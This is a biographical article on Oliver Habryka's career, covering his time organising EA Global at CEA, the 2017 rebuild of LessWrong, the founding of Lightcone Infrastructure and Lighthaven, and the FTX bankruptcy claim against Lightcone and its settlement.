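# Oliver Habryka's career, from EA Global to Lightcone Infrastructure

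## Who is Oliver Habryka, and what did Habryka do before LessWrong?

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It operates LessWrong, an internet forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in a former hotel. In July 2026 it added a funding platform, Lightcone Commons. Habryka came to this work as a student through two overlapping movements, the rationality community and effective altruism, and one of his first jobs was organising conferences for effective altruists. Most of the detail about those years comes from his own forum comments and podcast interviews, given well after the events, though a few documents from 2015 and 2016 confirm parts of it.

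### The two communities around 2015

The rationality community formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky first published on a shared blog, Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 founded LessWrong to host the essays and discussion of them. The best-known series, the Sequences, covers probability, bias and how to change one's mind. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, drew many more readers to the site.

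Many of these readers lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), taught reasoning skills at workshops. Habryka remembers a CFAR slogan that was hard even for insiders to understand. The slogan was roughly that CFAR's staff pursued rationality for its own sake, and did so for the sake of existential risk (the risk of human extinction).

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. A member might give to charities with strong evidence behind them, pledge a tenth of their future income through the group Giving What We Can, or choose a career with advice from the group 80,000 Hours. The movement was still young in late 2015, when Effective Altruism Outreach, a movement-building team, wrote in a fundraising appeal that the name was about four years old.

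The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit with roots in Oxford, supports the effective altruism movement and runs its main conference series, EA Global. According to Habryka, CEA began as a charity that existed so that Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours could share one legal entity, and it had no full-time staff or active director of its own.

Effective altruism (EA) started from charity and the rationalist community from clear thinking, but they shared many members. People from both lived in the same group houses and depended on the same few donors. LessWrong users debated which careers would earn the most money to give away. The major themes of the first EA conference, in 2013, included global poverty, animal welfare, building the movement and the long-term future, which for many rationalists meant AI. People who joined one community soon met members of the other, as Habryka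 did.

### A student in Berkeley

Habryka went to school in Germany and found LessWrong as a teenager. He recalls reading the comments under one of the Sequences essays, where two strangers were arguing about why some services keep getting more expensive. One of them looked at the other's evidence and conceded. Habryka had never seen that happen online and wrote to a friend about it in capital letters. He says this was in 2014, when he was 15 or 16, but he was at university by early 2015, so either the year or the age is probably wrong.

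The forum also influenced where Habryka went. People there kept concluding that software engineering paid well and let people think for themselves. Habryka estimated that he could earn $150,000 to $250,000 a year as a software engineer in the United States, compared with 50,000 to 70,000 in Germany, and he has called this one of his top reasons for wanting to move.

The record of Habryka's education is patchy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Effective Altruists of Berkeley, June 19, 2015* (2015) identifies him as a student at the University of California, Berkeley. His 2017 plan for LessWrong mentions his time as a computer science undergraduate. He has said that he had only recently moved to the US and started his degree when he took on a project that culminated in March 2015, which suggests that he enrolled in 2014. He has talked at length about these years without mentioning a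 graduation, so it is unclear whether he finished his degree.

That project was a set of parties to mark the end of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Yudkowsky published the last chapters on 14 March 2015 and urged readers to celebrate with whoever lived nearby. Habryka says that he ran the whole effort and that it showed him how much one person could improve the community just by making things happen. Yudkowsky had a student named Oliver Habryka give a nonsensical speech in one of the closing chapters, which Habryka takes as thanks for the work. In Denver, an organiser who had struggled for months to get more than one or two people to a meetup booked a room for ten and had to move twice that night because more than forty came. The Denver group has met ever since.

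In the same spring, Habryka taught a student-led course on effective altruism at Berkeley with a fellow student, Ajeya Cotra. The course had a $10,000 grant from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that worked with Good Ventures, interviewed the organisers afterwards, so this account does not rely only on his word. Each week, the 18 students got $20 each to give to one of two charities. Once, the whole class had to agree on a single recipient, either the Methuselah Foundation or the Iodine Global Network, and argued for over an hour. Because there were fewer students than expected, these games used only 30% of the grant. The rest was for a final project, a contest to find a use for the money that would multiply its effect. Many students struggled to think of anything better than giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation.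 The winners proposed events at which other Berkeley students would take the Giving What We Can pledge.

Habryka told his interviewers that the choice of students mattered most in such a class, and that its formality had made people more active than a club would have. Cotra instead credited the discussions and the students' existing friendships. Neither could prove their view, because they had planned to survey the students before and after the class but never completed the second survey.

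The same notes contain the earliest outside evidence of Habryka's work with CEA. During the course, he and Tyler Alterman of CEA were designing a dinner template for EA groups elsewhere to copy, and CEA paid for the class dinners as a trial.

### From the EA Summits to EA Global

Leverage Research, not CEA, invented the EA conference. Leverage was a Bay Area organisation led by the philosopher Geoff Anders. Its staff studied psychology in the hope of making people and institutions several times more effective. It organised the EA Summits of 2013 and 2014, which *Leverage Research*, an online review of its output, describes as the precursor of EA Global. Habryka interned there in 2014. He trusted cognitive science at the time and argued about it with the staff, who held that the field's usual methods could not reliably detect small effects. He now thinks they were right.

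In *Clarifications on Leverage's historical involvement in EA* (2022), Habryka argues, according to a machine-written abstract, that Leverage was the first organisation to invest heavily in a global EA community. He gives Giving What We Can more credit for local groups, which existed earlier, but thinks Leverage did more to create a shared identity. Leverage's two summits are documented, but how much they shaped the movement's identity is a matter of judgement. Habryka has criticised Leverage harshly and has no obvious motive to exaggerate its role.

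By his account, people from Leverage and from the British side of EA agreed after the 2014 summit that CEA might take over the big conferences. To do so, CEA had to become a real organisation. Neil Bowerman became director and recruited Kerry Vaughan. Alterman joined next, then Habryka. They worked remotely at first, but more and more of the activity took place in the Bay Area. The team became Effective Altruism Outreach, which had three members at the start of 2015. Besides the conferences, its staff ran the website effectivealtruism.org and a scheme to fund new projects, and promoted books by the philosophers Peter Singer and Will MacAskill.

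Habryka wrote on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, that he worked at CEA in 2015 and 2016 and ran EA Global in both years. According to the Fistula Foundation's *CEO Kate Grant Speaks at Oxford University* (2015), the 2015 edition took place in Oxford, in Melbourne and at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, with Elon Musk among the speakers. The outreach team reported that total attendance was 400% higher than at the previous year's summit. In 2016 the conference moved to Habryka's own university, Berkeley. The programme for EA Global (2016) scheduled three days in August in Zellerbach Hall and other Berkeley buildings, with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein taking questions on the main stage.

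Habryka's exact role is less clear. He speaks mostly of logistics, and says that in 2015, while still a student, he had to fire the event director two weeks before the conference because the work was not getting done. He gives no job title. In the late-2015 appeal, the outreach team mentioned Vaughan, and a donor who replied praised talks by Vaughan and Alterman, but nobody there mentioned Habryka. This is consistent with his statement that he ran the events, but "ran" is his own word, and he was one of several people on a small team.

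### Inside CEA

Habryka still calls that team one of the most productive he has belonged to, but he says a good part of it was secretly working for Leverage. Leverage was unpopular with the rest of CEA, so staff who were close to it hid the connection. Some of them, he says, lived with Leverage's people, got housing and food from Leverage, and had a manager there as well as one at CEA. People at Leverage called them spies.

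The claim about secret reporting lines rests on Habryka's word, but there is other evidence of the broader entanglement with Leverage. Anders spoke at EA Global 2016 and Leverage held office hours there, so the association was not secret. That year CEA also launched the Pareto Fellowship, a programme for promising students, which Habryka came to regard as a recruiting channel for Leverage. The review of Leverage's output lists Leverage as an organiser of the fellowship. On its public list of mistakes, CEA has conceded that senior managers supervised the programme too little and that some applicants found the interviews unprofessional and deeply uncomfortable. For years that entry described the fellowship as the work of two CEA employees and did not mention Leverage.

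Habryka attributes the friction to different attitudes to conflict. Leverage had money from the investor Peter Thiel and, in Habryka's view, shared Thiel's belief that serious institutions expect to fight for their interests and prepare for it. Most effective altruists preferred to build useful things and stay out of politics, which left them at a disadvantage against people who focused on it. But he also faults CEA. In a farewell post to the EA Forum, he wrote that in 2015 he and his CEA colleagues routinely used "highly adversarial strategies" to control what people understood EA to mean, often to make independent voices from the internet less influential.

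His other complaints are about the honesty of CEA's leaders. He says that CEA's chief operating officer did most of the chief executive's job for more than a year, while MacAskill, who held the title, was busy promoting books, and that nobody told the American staff. He says the officer later told him that informing them would only have let them interfere. He also recalls that CEA announced a merger with Giving What We Can and almost completed it in the week of an EA Global. He guesses that managers chose that week because the people likely to object would be too busy. He seems to have been worn down by how little anybody minded, and he says he was miserable for a year and a half before he quit.

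Accounts differ on when Habryka left CEA. According to the forum comment, he was there in 2015 and 2016. In one interview he said he left in early to mid 2017, and in another he recalled having just left when he spent a New Year's Eve wondering what to do with his life. A departure around New Year 2017 fits most of these accounts.

### What he took from it

Habryka now says his worst mistake was keeping quiet. He left with serious concerns about CEA but published nothing about them until 2021 or 2022, because people kept telling him it would cause pointless drama. He grants that they had a point, since public accusations can set a mob on someone. But he says he now reacts with strong emotion whenever someone tells him criticism would hurt the movement.

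The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 strengthened that view. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had earlier started a trading firm, Alameda Research. Habryka says that people from CEA's leadership helped to found it and took ten or twenty of EA's most capable members with them. About half the staff later quit, partly over Bankman-Fried's character, yet effective altruists kept vouching for him. Habryka holds himself partly responsible because he had helped to build the organisation and the conferences that gave these people their standing. An interviewer objected that he had already left and had no say in the business. That objection is fair when applied to the fraud, and Habryka may be overrating a conference organiser's influence when he accepts some of the blame for it. It is easier to accept his narrower regret that he knew first-hand how some of these people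 operated and could have published it years earlier.

Habryka has drawn fewer explicit lessons about events. He remains proud of the logistics of both EA Globals. The next large gathering of his own, in 2021, had no talks and kept sessions to nine or ten people, because he thought nobody in a big audience really takes part. This was very different from EA Global's keynote in Zellerbach Hall, though he did not trace the format back to EA Global when he explained it.

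After CEA, Habryka worked very briefly at Arbital, a site Yudkowsky had helped start as a kind of successor to Wikipedia, with room for arguments as well as facts. Arbital soon shut down. Habryka then considered either building a community of practice for forecasters or reviving LessWrong. He chose LessWrong, though he remembers the decision as close.

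## How did Habryka rebuild LessWrong?

LessWrong was in decline when Habryka chose it over forecasting. According to the EA Forum's entry on the site, its two best-known writers had drifted away around 2013, Yudkowsky to write fan fiction and Scott Alexander to write his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015 activity was a fraction of its level in the best years. Habryka adds that Yudkowsky had fallen out with some moderators and readers and did not want to spend his life moderating an internet forum.

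The software made things worse. The site ran on a copy of Reddit's code from about 2009, and almost every developer who tried to work on it gave up. One angry user created hundreds of fake accounts a day and used them to vote down people he disliked. Reddit eventually fixed this weakness in its own code. LessWrong's moderators had no tools for tracing the accounts, and they could not search the database because it was on another company's servers. People spent hours a day trying to undo the votes.

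Nobody had clear authority to fix any of this. One user complained that he could see three logos at the top of the page but could not tell who owned or moderated the site. Habryka estimated that even a small feature, such as posts that link to outside articles, required three weeks of collecting permissions. He thought the lack of clear authority mattered more than any flaw in the site's culture, because forums decay unless someone has the job of looking after them. He had also made the mistake of putting off work on LessWrong for months because he vaguely expected Arbital to solve the problem.

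### Scott Alexander's doubts

Alexander explained his scepticism about a revival in a Reddit comment, which Habryka reprinted in his September 2017 plan for the new site. He wrote that Yudkowsky could make decision theory, metaphysics and self-help feel like parts of one philosophy, and could write about odd subjects without sounding like a crank. When other people tried, the result was a random bulletin board, and some of it was embarrassing. The norm against politics was vague and poorly enforced. Good writers moved to their own blogs and left the site to newcomers, which gave good writers another reason to stay away. Alexander thought the revival projects were trying to break this vicious circle while ignoring most of its causes, "which is going to doom them".

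Habryka answered by recalling his time as an undergraduate. Students say naive things about their subjects (one hoped to end political corruption with a web app), he argued, and they learn when someone explains why an idea is bad. He thought any forum that takes in new members will produce similar writing. His interviews with leading commenters suggested that people needed three to six months before they felt comfortable commenting often, and six to eight before they posted often. He wanted beginners to be able to write without everyone else having to read their work. In his view, most of Alexander's complaints arose because the site did not separate good posts from bad ones and nobody enforced the rules against people who could not contribute.

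This deals well with the embarrassing posts but less well with the loss of Yudkowsky. Habryka listed several other people who could write sensibly on the same subjects, but none of them had tied those subjects together as Yudkowsky had. A commenter thought the plan missed another cause, the loss of insightful, unusual people who argued with each other for fun.

### The relaunch

Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, had tried to save the site before Habryka did. In *LessWrong 2.0* (2015), Graves reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI research nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and Trike Apps, the company that hosted the site, were willing to make changes and pay for them. He had also asked prominent writers who had left whether they would return if everyone came back at once, and all who replied were interested. But he lacked some of the skills for the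 job, as he later admitted, and never had time to make it his priority.

Anna Salamon of CFAR then argued that the community needed a single place for its conversation, where people could assume that others had read the same things and would answer their arguments. In the discussion that followed, users called for one person to take charge and more or less agreed on Graves as "benevolent dictator for life". Habryka says he learned of this only when he told Graves he might like to revive LessWrong. He asked if he could, and Graves said yes.

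By September 2017 Habryka had been the main person on the project for four months, and Ben Pace had joined him full-time. Graves gave part-time support from MIRI, Raymond Arnold did part-time web development, and Harmanas Chopra helped build the voting system and interview users. CEA, which Habryka had just left unhappily, gave $80,000. Eric Rogstad gave another $10,000 and helped with the site's architecture. CFAR was the project's legal home, which helped with the accounting and made donations tax-deductible.

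Habryka has said that he founded the team, and he remembers Graves as having no plans for the site. Graves's account, in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), begins two years earlier with his own proposal, but credits Habryka with "the lion's share" of the work after Habryka joined. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since Graves had the authority and had done the early diplomacy, and Habryka turned the idea into a full-time project. But Habryka was not the only founder. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017), which announced the closed beta, presented the site as a project of Habryka, Pace and Graves, and Habryka wrote that Pace was "basically co-running the project" with him.

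Habryka says he was not very good at coding when he began, and some of what he wrote slowed the site down for years. He put as much weight on reliability as on software. Authors kept telling him they did not want to contribute because they expected the site to decline, so he promised the main contributors that he would keep it healthy and running for five years. He also came to think that much of the redesign's benefit came from showing people that somebody cared about the site.

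The team tested the site privately at lesserwrong.com and opened it to everyone on 20 September 2017. The last step was a vote on whether it should take over the lesswrong.com address. Users could vote if they had at least 1,000 karma (points earned when others vote for a user's writing) when the team announced the vote that September. Under the rules in *Leaving beta* (2018), the move would go ahead unless more than half of the voters opposed it. According to *LW migration announcement* (2018), 102 people voted to migrate and 15 to archive the site, and the team set the switch for 22 March.

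Supporters cast 87% of the votes, but only 117 of the 376 eligible users voted, so supporters made up 27% of the electorate. The alternative was also unattractive, because the team expected to turn LessWrong into an archive if it lost the vote. The result shows that few veterans wanted to stop Habryka, but it doesn't show how many were enthusiastic.

### Posts, votes and moderators

Habryka thought the community's biggest problem was that it could not build on its own ideas. People had good discussions on Facebook and forgot them a week later. He compared this to physics with no journals and only one textbook, about a decade old. The new front page therefore prominently featured the community's core writing. At first this meant the Sequences, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and a selection of Alexander's essays, though Habryka expected the choice to change over time. Any user could also arrange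 posts into a new sequence, which others could vote and comment on.

To separate good posts from bad ones, Habryka planned to show each new post at first only to subscribers and on its author's own page, which worked like a personal blog. A moderator, or an author with enough karma, could then promote it to the front page. The front page ranked posts by karma and age, so that good posts stayed visible longer but eventually made way for new ones.

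Votes no longer counted equally, and those from users with more karma carried more weight. At first, a vote's weight was the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma. Someone with 25 points cast votes worth 2, and someone with 3,125 points cast votes worth 5, so each extra unit of weight took five times as much karma. Habryka reasoned that people who often had real insights were better at spotting them in others. Karma thresholds also made fake accounts harder to set up.

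He experimented with a more ambitious system, based on the method Google used to rank web pages. In it, how much a user is trusted depends on how much other trusted users vote for them. This definition is circular, but linear algebra can solve it. One commenter warned that people could manufacture trust with fake accounts unless the calculation started from a few named ones.

Alexander and others liked having their own blogs partly for the independence, so the team let trusted authors moderate the discussions under their posts, hoping that different styles of moderation would compete. It released the tools in February 2018 with *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*. Authors with 50 karma could ban a commenter from the posts on their personal blogs, and those with 2,000 could also ban commenters from their front-page posts.

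Much of this design has lasted. LessWrong still distinguishes personal posts from front-page posts, weights votes, and lets authors ban commenters. By 2018 the software set vote weights using a fixed table of karma thresholds, with no web-style calculation of trust. The team had also planned a large "Sunshine Regiment" of trusted users who could hide comments and pause threads, but by 2025 Habryka, as head administrator, was responsible for the hardest moderation decisions.

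In 2025 the team moved the site to a different software framework because the original code had become tangled and slow. The move took about eight months of staff time, and some of Habryka's staff disagreed with the decision. The team also added a feed to the front page that is meant to show each reader what they want to see, though Habryka admits that it shows him too many old posts.

### Two more forums

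The same software soon ran two other sites. One was the AI Alignment Forum, which the team built for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its posts also appear on LessWrong. Habryka's team says that in 2017 an outsider could hardly learn the field from public material, because so much of the knowledge was shared in conversations with a few researchers, mostly around MIRI and Paul Christiano. By 2020, the team says, 20 to 30 hours of reading was enough to get started. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that year that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

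The other was the EA Forum. Trike Apps, which hosted that site too, was going to stop at the end of 2018, so CEA needed new software. It considered buying an off-the-shelf product, repairing the old code and building its own system, but chose LessWrong's code. Habryka's team had already moved one community off a very similar platform, worked near CEA's developers in Berkeley and agreed to provide support. CEA kept its own copy of the code and planned to send most improvements back to LessWrong, so that each forum would benefit from work on the other.

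CEA also adopted LessWrong's weighted voting. An ordinary vote was worth one to three points, and a strong vote, cast by holding down the button, could be worth up to 16. CEA acknowledged that this was more "elitist" but thought that proven contributors should have more say. One commenter worried that the system might be subtly damaging motivation on LessWrong, in which case both communities would now suffer from the same mistake.

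### Signs of recovery

In an outside assessment, *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere accepted that the LessWrong community had recovered from its earlier decline. He called his work fairly uncertain and did not put a number on the value of any organisation he reviewed. The EA Forum's entry also reports a recovery, but it cites Sempere, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

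In his fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, Habryka reported that LessWrong had 4.2 million users and 22 million page views that year, according to Google Analytics. He said this was almost twice as many users as in previous years, but he was comparing 2025 with the site's recent past, not its first peak. Some of the growth also has little to do with the forum's quality, because chatbots now send hundreds or thousands of people there every day. Chatbots also help people write large numbers of poor submissions, which moderators have to reject.

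Users published 748 posts in November 2025, though 212 were by participants in a month-long residency that required them to publish every day. The residents' posts earned an average of about 50 karma, compared with 28 for the rest.

Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, thought surveys from 2020 and 2023 were good evidence that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had greatly influenced careers in AI safety. The surveys had about 200 and 350 respondents, who were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks. But Rose warned that such surveys are bad at detecting harm, since the people who answer them are likely to be those who benefited. Rose also warned that extra money might achieve much less than earlier money had, because users write most of the content.

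When an interviewer asked how good LessWrong was at its original purpose of teaching people to reason, Habryka said that "on a cosmic scale, it sucks", because it had no exercises and no active group of people practising together. He still thought it did a little better than most of the world. By then, Ruben Bloom had been running the site day to day for about a year and a half while Habryka worked on offline projects.

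### The ban of Said Achmiz

Habryka kept the final say on moderation, and in August 2025 he used it to ban Said Achmiz for three years. Achmiz had been commenting since before the relaunch and was a leading contributor to GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading the site. He often asked authors bluntly for a definition or an example. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Habryka wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. Moderators first warned Achmiz around 2017, and in 2023 Arnold limited him to three comments per post per week for three months.

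Habryka's case rested largely on the effort of replying to critics. He guessed that a good answer to a critical comment takes about five times as long to write as the comment. The critic can stop replying at any point, but readers may think less of an author who does. Habryka accused Achmiz of asking questions that could be read as either curiosity or an attack, and of denying that they were attacks whenever someone objected. He feared that this would discourage authors and make LessWrong a place for sneering. He also suspected that only moderators and a few very active users voted deep inside these threads, and that their votes, which carried extra weight, gave authors a false idea of what the wider site thought. He had not checked the voting data, but if he was right, the karma system he introduced had made the problem worse.

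Achmiz replied that Habryka had presented a disagreement about how to run a forum as a failure to learn. He suggested milder remedies, such as letting users ignore each other or creating separate sections with different standards of rigour. In May 2026 a friend of Achmiz, who had written more than 100 posts for the site, published a longer rebuttal, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. The friend pointed out that in 2017 Habryka had endorsed Salamon's call for one place where the whole community could talk, but now told unhappy users they could go elsewhere. Authors who disliked Achmiz could already ban him from their own posts, and eight users had done so.

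Habryka did not think that was enough, because Achmiz had publicly criticised authors for using those bans and had resumed doing so after the 2023 restriction. The friend read those comments and found them reasonable. Some were just replies that Achmiz could no longer post in the original discussion.

Habryka claimed that many top authors had given Achmiz as a main reason for not posting, and earlier that summer he had named Alexander and the blogger Jacob Falkovich among those Achmiz had discouraged. When the friend asked, Alexander said he had "no direct opinion" of Achmiz and remembered no personal experience with him, though he later said that he trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation around 2019. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz had changed from bad to good. But Duncan Sabien, a prominent author, had said that he kept an essay off LessWrong because of Achmiz,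 and several other users had publicly complained about Achmiz. Habryka still seems to have overstated how many leading authors Achmiz had put off.

Habryka says he would have made the same decision even if no prominent authors had complained. He had considered appointing independent judges for such cases but thought that panels tend to do their work half-heartedly and care most about making decisions that are easy to defend. He preferred to take personal responsibility. Users who object can argue with him or leave. They can also try to persuade Yudkowsky to make someone else head moderator, or Lightcone's board to replace him as chief executive.

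## How did a website team come to run a campus?

Habryka's team regularly interviewed the LessWrong writers it most valued and asked what was holding them back. Around 2020, the writers began to say they needed co-founders and collaborators, better feedback, and somewhere to work through ideas with others. Habryka concluded that new website features would not meet these needs, and that the team would have to do some of its work offline to keep helping people make progress on rationality and AI.

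Many people left the Bay Area during the pandemic, because it made little sense to pay $3,500 a month for a studio flat while staying indoors. As restrictions eased, Habryka saw a chance to plan the community's meeting places almost from scratch.

By then the website was only one of the team's projects. The team had also built grantmaking software for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and helped to run hundreds of meetups for readers of Scott Alexander's blog. Sharing a name with the website had become confusing. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021), Habryka recalled telling a meeting that LessWrong had to decide what the LessWrong team's top priority for LessWrong should be. His colleagues laughed, and he knew they needed a new name. The name they chose refers to a light cone, the region of space and time that a signal from one point can ever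 reach. Habryka liked it as a symbol of how much of the universe humanity might one day fill with flourishing life.

Habryka was chief executive of the renamed organisation, Ruben Bloom led the website, and a separate team began planning a campus. The announcement invited applications from anyone who wanted to build one for 1,000 people. Lightcone offered salaries 30% below what a candidate could earn in industry, starting at about $150,000. Some readers objected that effective altruism had plenty of money, and one argued that paying people less because they share your values rewards them for hiding those values. Lightcone has kept the policy, though Habryka says pay has since drifted below that level.

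### The summit at the ranch

The campus idea grew out of the Sanity and Survival Summit, the gathering without talks that Habryka ran in 2021. He invited people who he thought lived up to the ideals of the Sequences and might matter to humanity's future. He later said about 80 people attended, but the renaming announcement, written soon after the summit, mentions a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people, almost certainly the same event.

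Anyone who wanted to lead a session had to write a memo of at least two pages. The session began with ten minutes or more of silence while everyone read the memo and wrote comments on it. Attendees then questioned the author and usually moved on to a group activity. Habryka took the idea from Amazon, where meetings about important decisions start the same way. The memos helped people choose between sessions and made it less painful to miss one, because anyone could read the argument later and find its author.

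The venue was a ranch with five buildings around a large field. People talked on the porches or on couches in the middle, far enough apart for privacy, but anyone could look across the field and see where everybody was. Habryka calls this "privacy with mutual visibility". Someone who walked towards a conversation had 15 or 20 seconds to see whether the group was turning to welcome them. When an interviewer suggested that this required more social skill than rationalists are known for, Habryka said it had not been a problem. The organisers had also acted out possible replies at the start, such as telling a newcomer to listen for 20 minutes before speaking.

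On the last day, Habryka asked whether he should build a permanent campus. He estimated that 75% to 80% of those present said they would seriously consider changing their lives, including where they lived, to be part of one. He recognised that the sample was biased, because they had just spent a year and a half mostly at home and then several days among friends. He considered the Presidio, a federal park in San Francisco, and was fond of Treasure Island, halfway across the bay. He chose Berkeley because so many of the people he wanted were already tied to it.

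### The offices

Lightcone started with rented offices in Berkeley, which it opened in August 2021 to people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Habryka and Ben Pace put the monthly costs at $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors. With staff time, the total was about $1.4 million a year. Between 500 and 600 people used the offices at some point, and three organisations had their main office there.

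Lightcone closed the offices on 24 March 2023. Habryka explained that he had treated the whole ecosystem as roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so that giving it more resources was bound to help. He had started to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse made his doubts much worse. He no longer felt he could justify spending so much to help everything around him grow.

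Much of his worry was about AI companies. He thought people and ideas from the AI safety world had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably sped up the technology they feared. One of his examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers had helped develop. The method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Habryka argued that it made AI systems commercially useful, which attracted investment, and that it could make a dangerous system look safe. He also thought Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders, and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders.

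If other people would have built the same systems at about the same time, the safety community did much less harm than Habryka feared. His evidence against this was that people who worried about AI had contributed far more than their share of progress in it. But he conceded that this might be because the community attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas, and he described himself as quite uncertain. He also suspected his own motives, since people often invent sophisticated reasons for disliking a social scene that has become more professional.

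Some of his regrets were about the offices themselves. He feared he had created an inner circle with a hierarchy based on the wrong things. He had kept out interesting but slightly awkward people because of social pressure, and he called this "probably a terrible mistake".

Pace shared the wider doubts and also had practical complaints. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in an office to understand how it was working, and Lightcone now had a second site to look after. An office was also hard to experiment with, because its users mostly wanted to have a desk and be left alone. He saw few new collaborations except between people who already knew each other well. He would have preferred something like a continuous festival, with workshops and retreats for different audiences and perhaps a small office for independent researchers.

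Lighthaven later came close to that description. Lightcone had planned to move the offices into the hotel it was renovating, but it had already bought the building when it decided against this. Habryka no longer wanted to support the community indiscriminately, but he was still excited about the campus, where he could choose projects one at a time and charge for the space.

His doubts persisted. In his November 2024 appeal to donors, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, he wrote that he knew of no organisation that had reduced the risk from AI more cost-effectively than Lightcone over the previous five years, but he also guessed that the wider community had done about as much harm as good.

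### Buying the Rose Garden Inn

Lightcone completed its $16.5 million purchase of the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Tallinn provided the mortgage, which Habryka puts at $20 million. He says $3.5 million of it went towards renovation. Lightcone pays $1 million a year in interest, or about 5%.

Habryka has put the cost of the renovation at about $6 million and, elsewhere, at $7 million to $8 million. The higher figure includes $1.2 million for the property next door, which accounts for most of the difference. Water damage and mould made the work much more expensive than he had expected. His staff, who had mostly been web developers, managed the construction for a year, and he regards this as proof that hiring generalists is worthwhile.

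The finished campus covers about 30,000 square feet. Habryka took design ideas from the ranch and from the architect Christopher Alexander, whose book *A Pattern Language* describes what makes shared places pleasant to use. At an ordinary conference, people end up standing in corridors in groups of 20 or more. Lighthaven has many nooks, indoors and out, for up to about eight people, so larger groups tend to break up. Habryka hopes that some weekend visitors will return for longer programmes and that a few will stay for years. In late 2024 he counted only six long-term residents, and he thought it would take another two or three years to tell whether the campus was improving the community's research and writing.

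He also doubts that anyone would have funded Lighthaven without FTX. FTX's philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and he never meant the campus to cover its costs. He says FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven, though it did put up a $1 million deposit for the purchase.

### The FTX claim

That deposit became part of a lawsuit. Bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover some of the money it gave away shortly before it collapsed, even from people who knew nothing of any fraud. FTX and related companies sued in Delaware on 13 May 2024, as part of FTX's main bankruptcy case, number 22-11068, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The defendants were CFAR (still Lightcone's legal home), two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation.

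The reported sums differ. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, drawing on Guardian reporting, listed $4.9 million in transfers during 2022, plus the $1 million deposit. Habryka replied on the EA Forum that Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and had never owned the deposit, which the title company still held because FTX's staff had left before it could return the money. His figures total about $5 million, so the $4.9 million probably already included the deposit.

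A commenter asked why Lightcone had not returned the money, as two other EA charities had done. Habryka answered that Lightcone had spent or committed almost all of it before anyone knew about the fraud, and was in debt for much of 2023. Lightcone had offered FTX's estate about $700,000, most of what it had left, and the estate had refused without a counter-offer. He had also asked Open Philanthropy for money to repay FTX's creditors, but it declined.

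The estate complained that it had written to CFAR for months and received no answer. Habryka admitted that he had ignored some of the letters. He said every bankruptcy lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait, but he now thought that was bad advice. He called "my lawyer told me so" a poor excuse for immoral behaviour, though he did not feel very guilty about it. He also thought the law should protect charities better. Another commenter replied that a charity at least gets some use out of such gifts, while the people FTX defrauded get nothing. That is a strong reply to his complaint about the law, but it does not show how Lightcone could have repaid money it no longer had.

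Lightcone settled later in 2024 for $1.7 million, according to Habryka, more than twice what it had first offered. Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Tallinn largely funds, provided the money as an advance on future donations. Legal fees came to another 15% of what FTX had given, and the case took up most of Habryka's energy for a year.

The Guardian had also criticised some of the speakers at events at Lighthaven, which is why Protos put "right-wing" in its headline. Other critics come from the AI safety community. Mikhail Samin, who advised donors not to support Lightcone, objected that the venue had hosted an event with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He also accused Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals. Habryka reprinted Samin's summary of these objections in his next appeal for money.

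### Losing Good Ventures

After FTX collapsed, Lightcone had to cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million. Renovation had cost more than planned and grants had come in lower, so in *Open Thread 282* on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked wealthy readers for gifts of at least six figures. The cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million in 2023.

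After FTX, Lightcone lost a second of its three biggest funders, Open Philanthropy, which left only SFF. Habryka wrote in the 2024 appeal that Good Ventures would no longer accept Open Philanthropy's recommendations to support Lightcone. He said Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might damage Dustin Moskovitz's reputation, and could fund almost nothing that involved building the rationality community. He believed most of its staff working on AI risk still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. A year later, after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving, he wrote that it seemed to have "some kind of blacklist".

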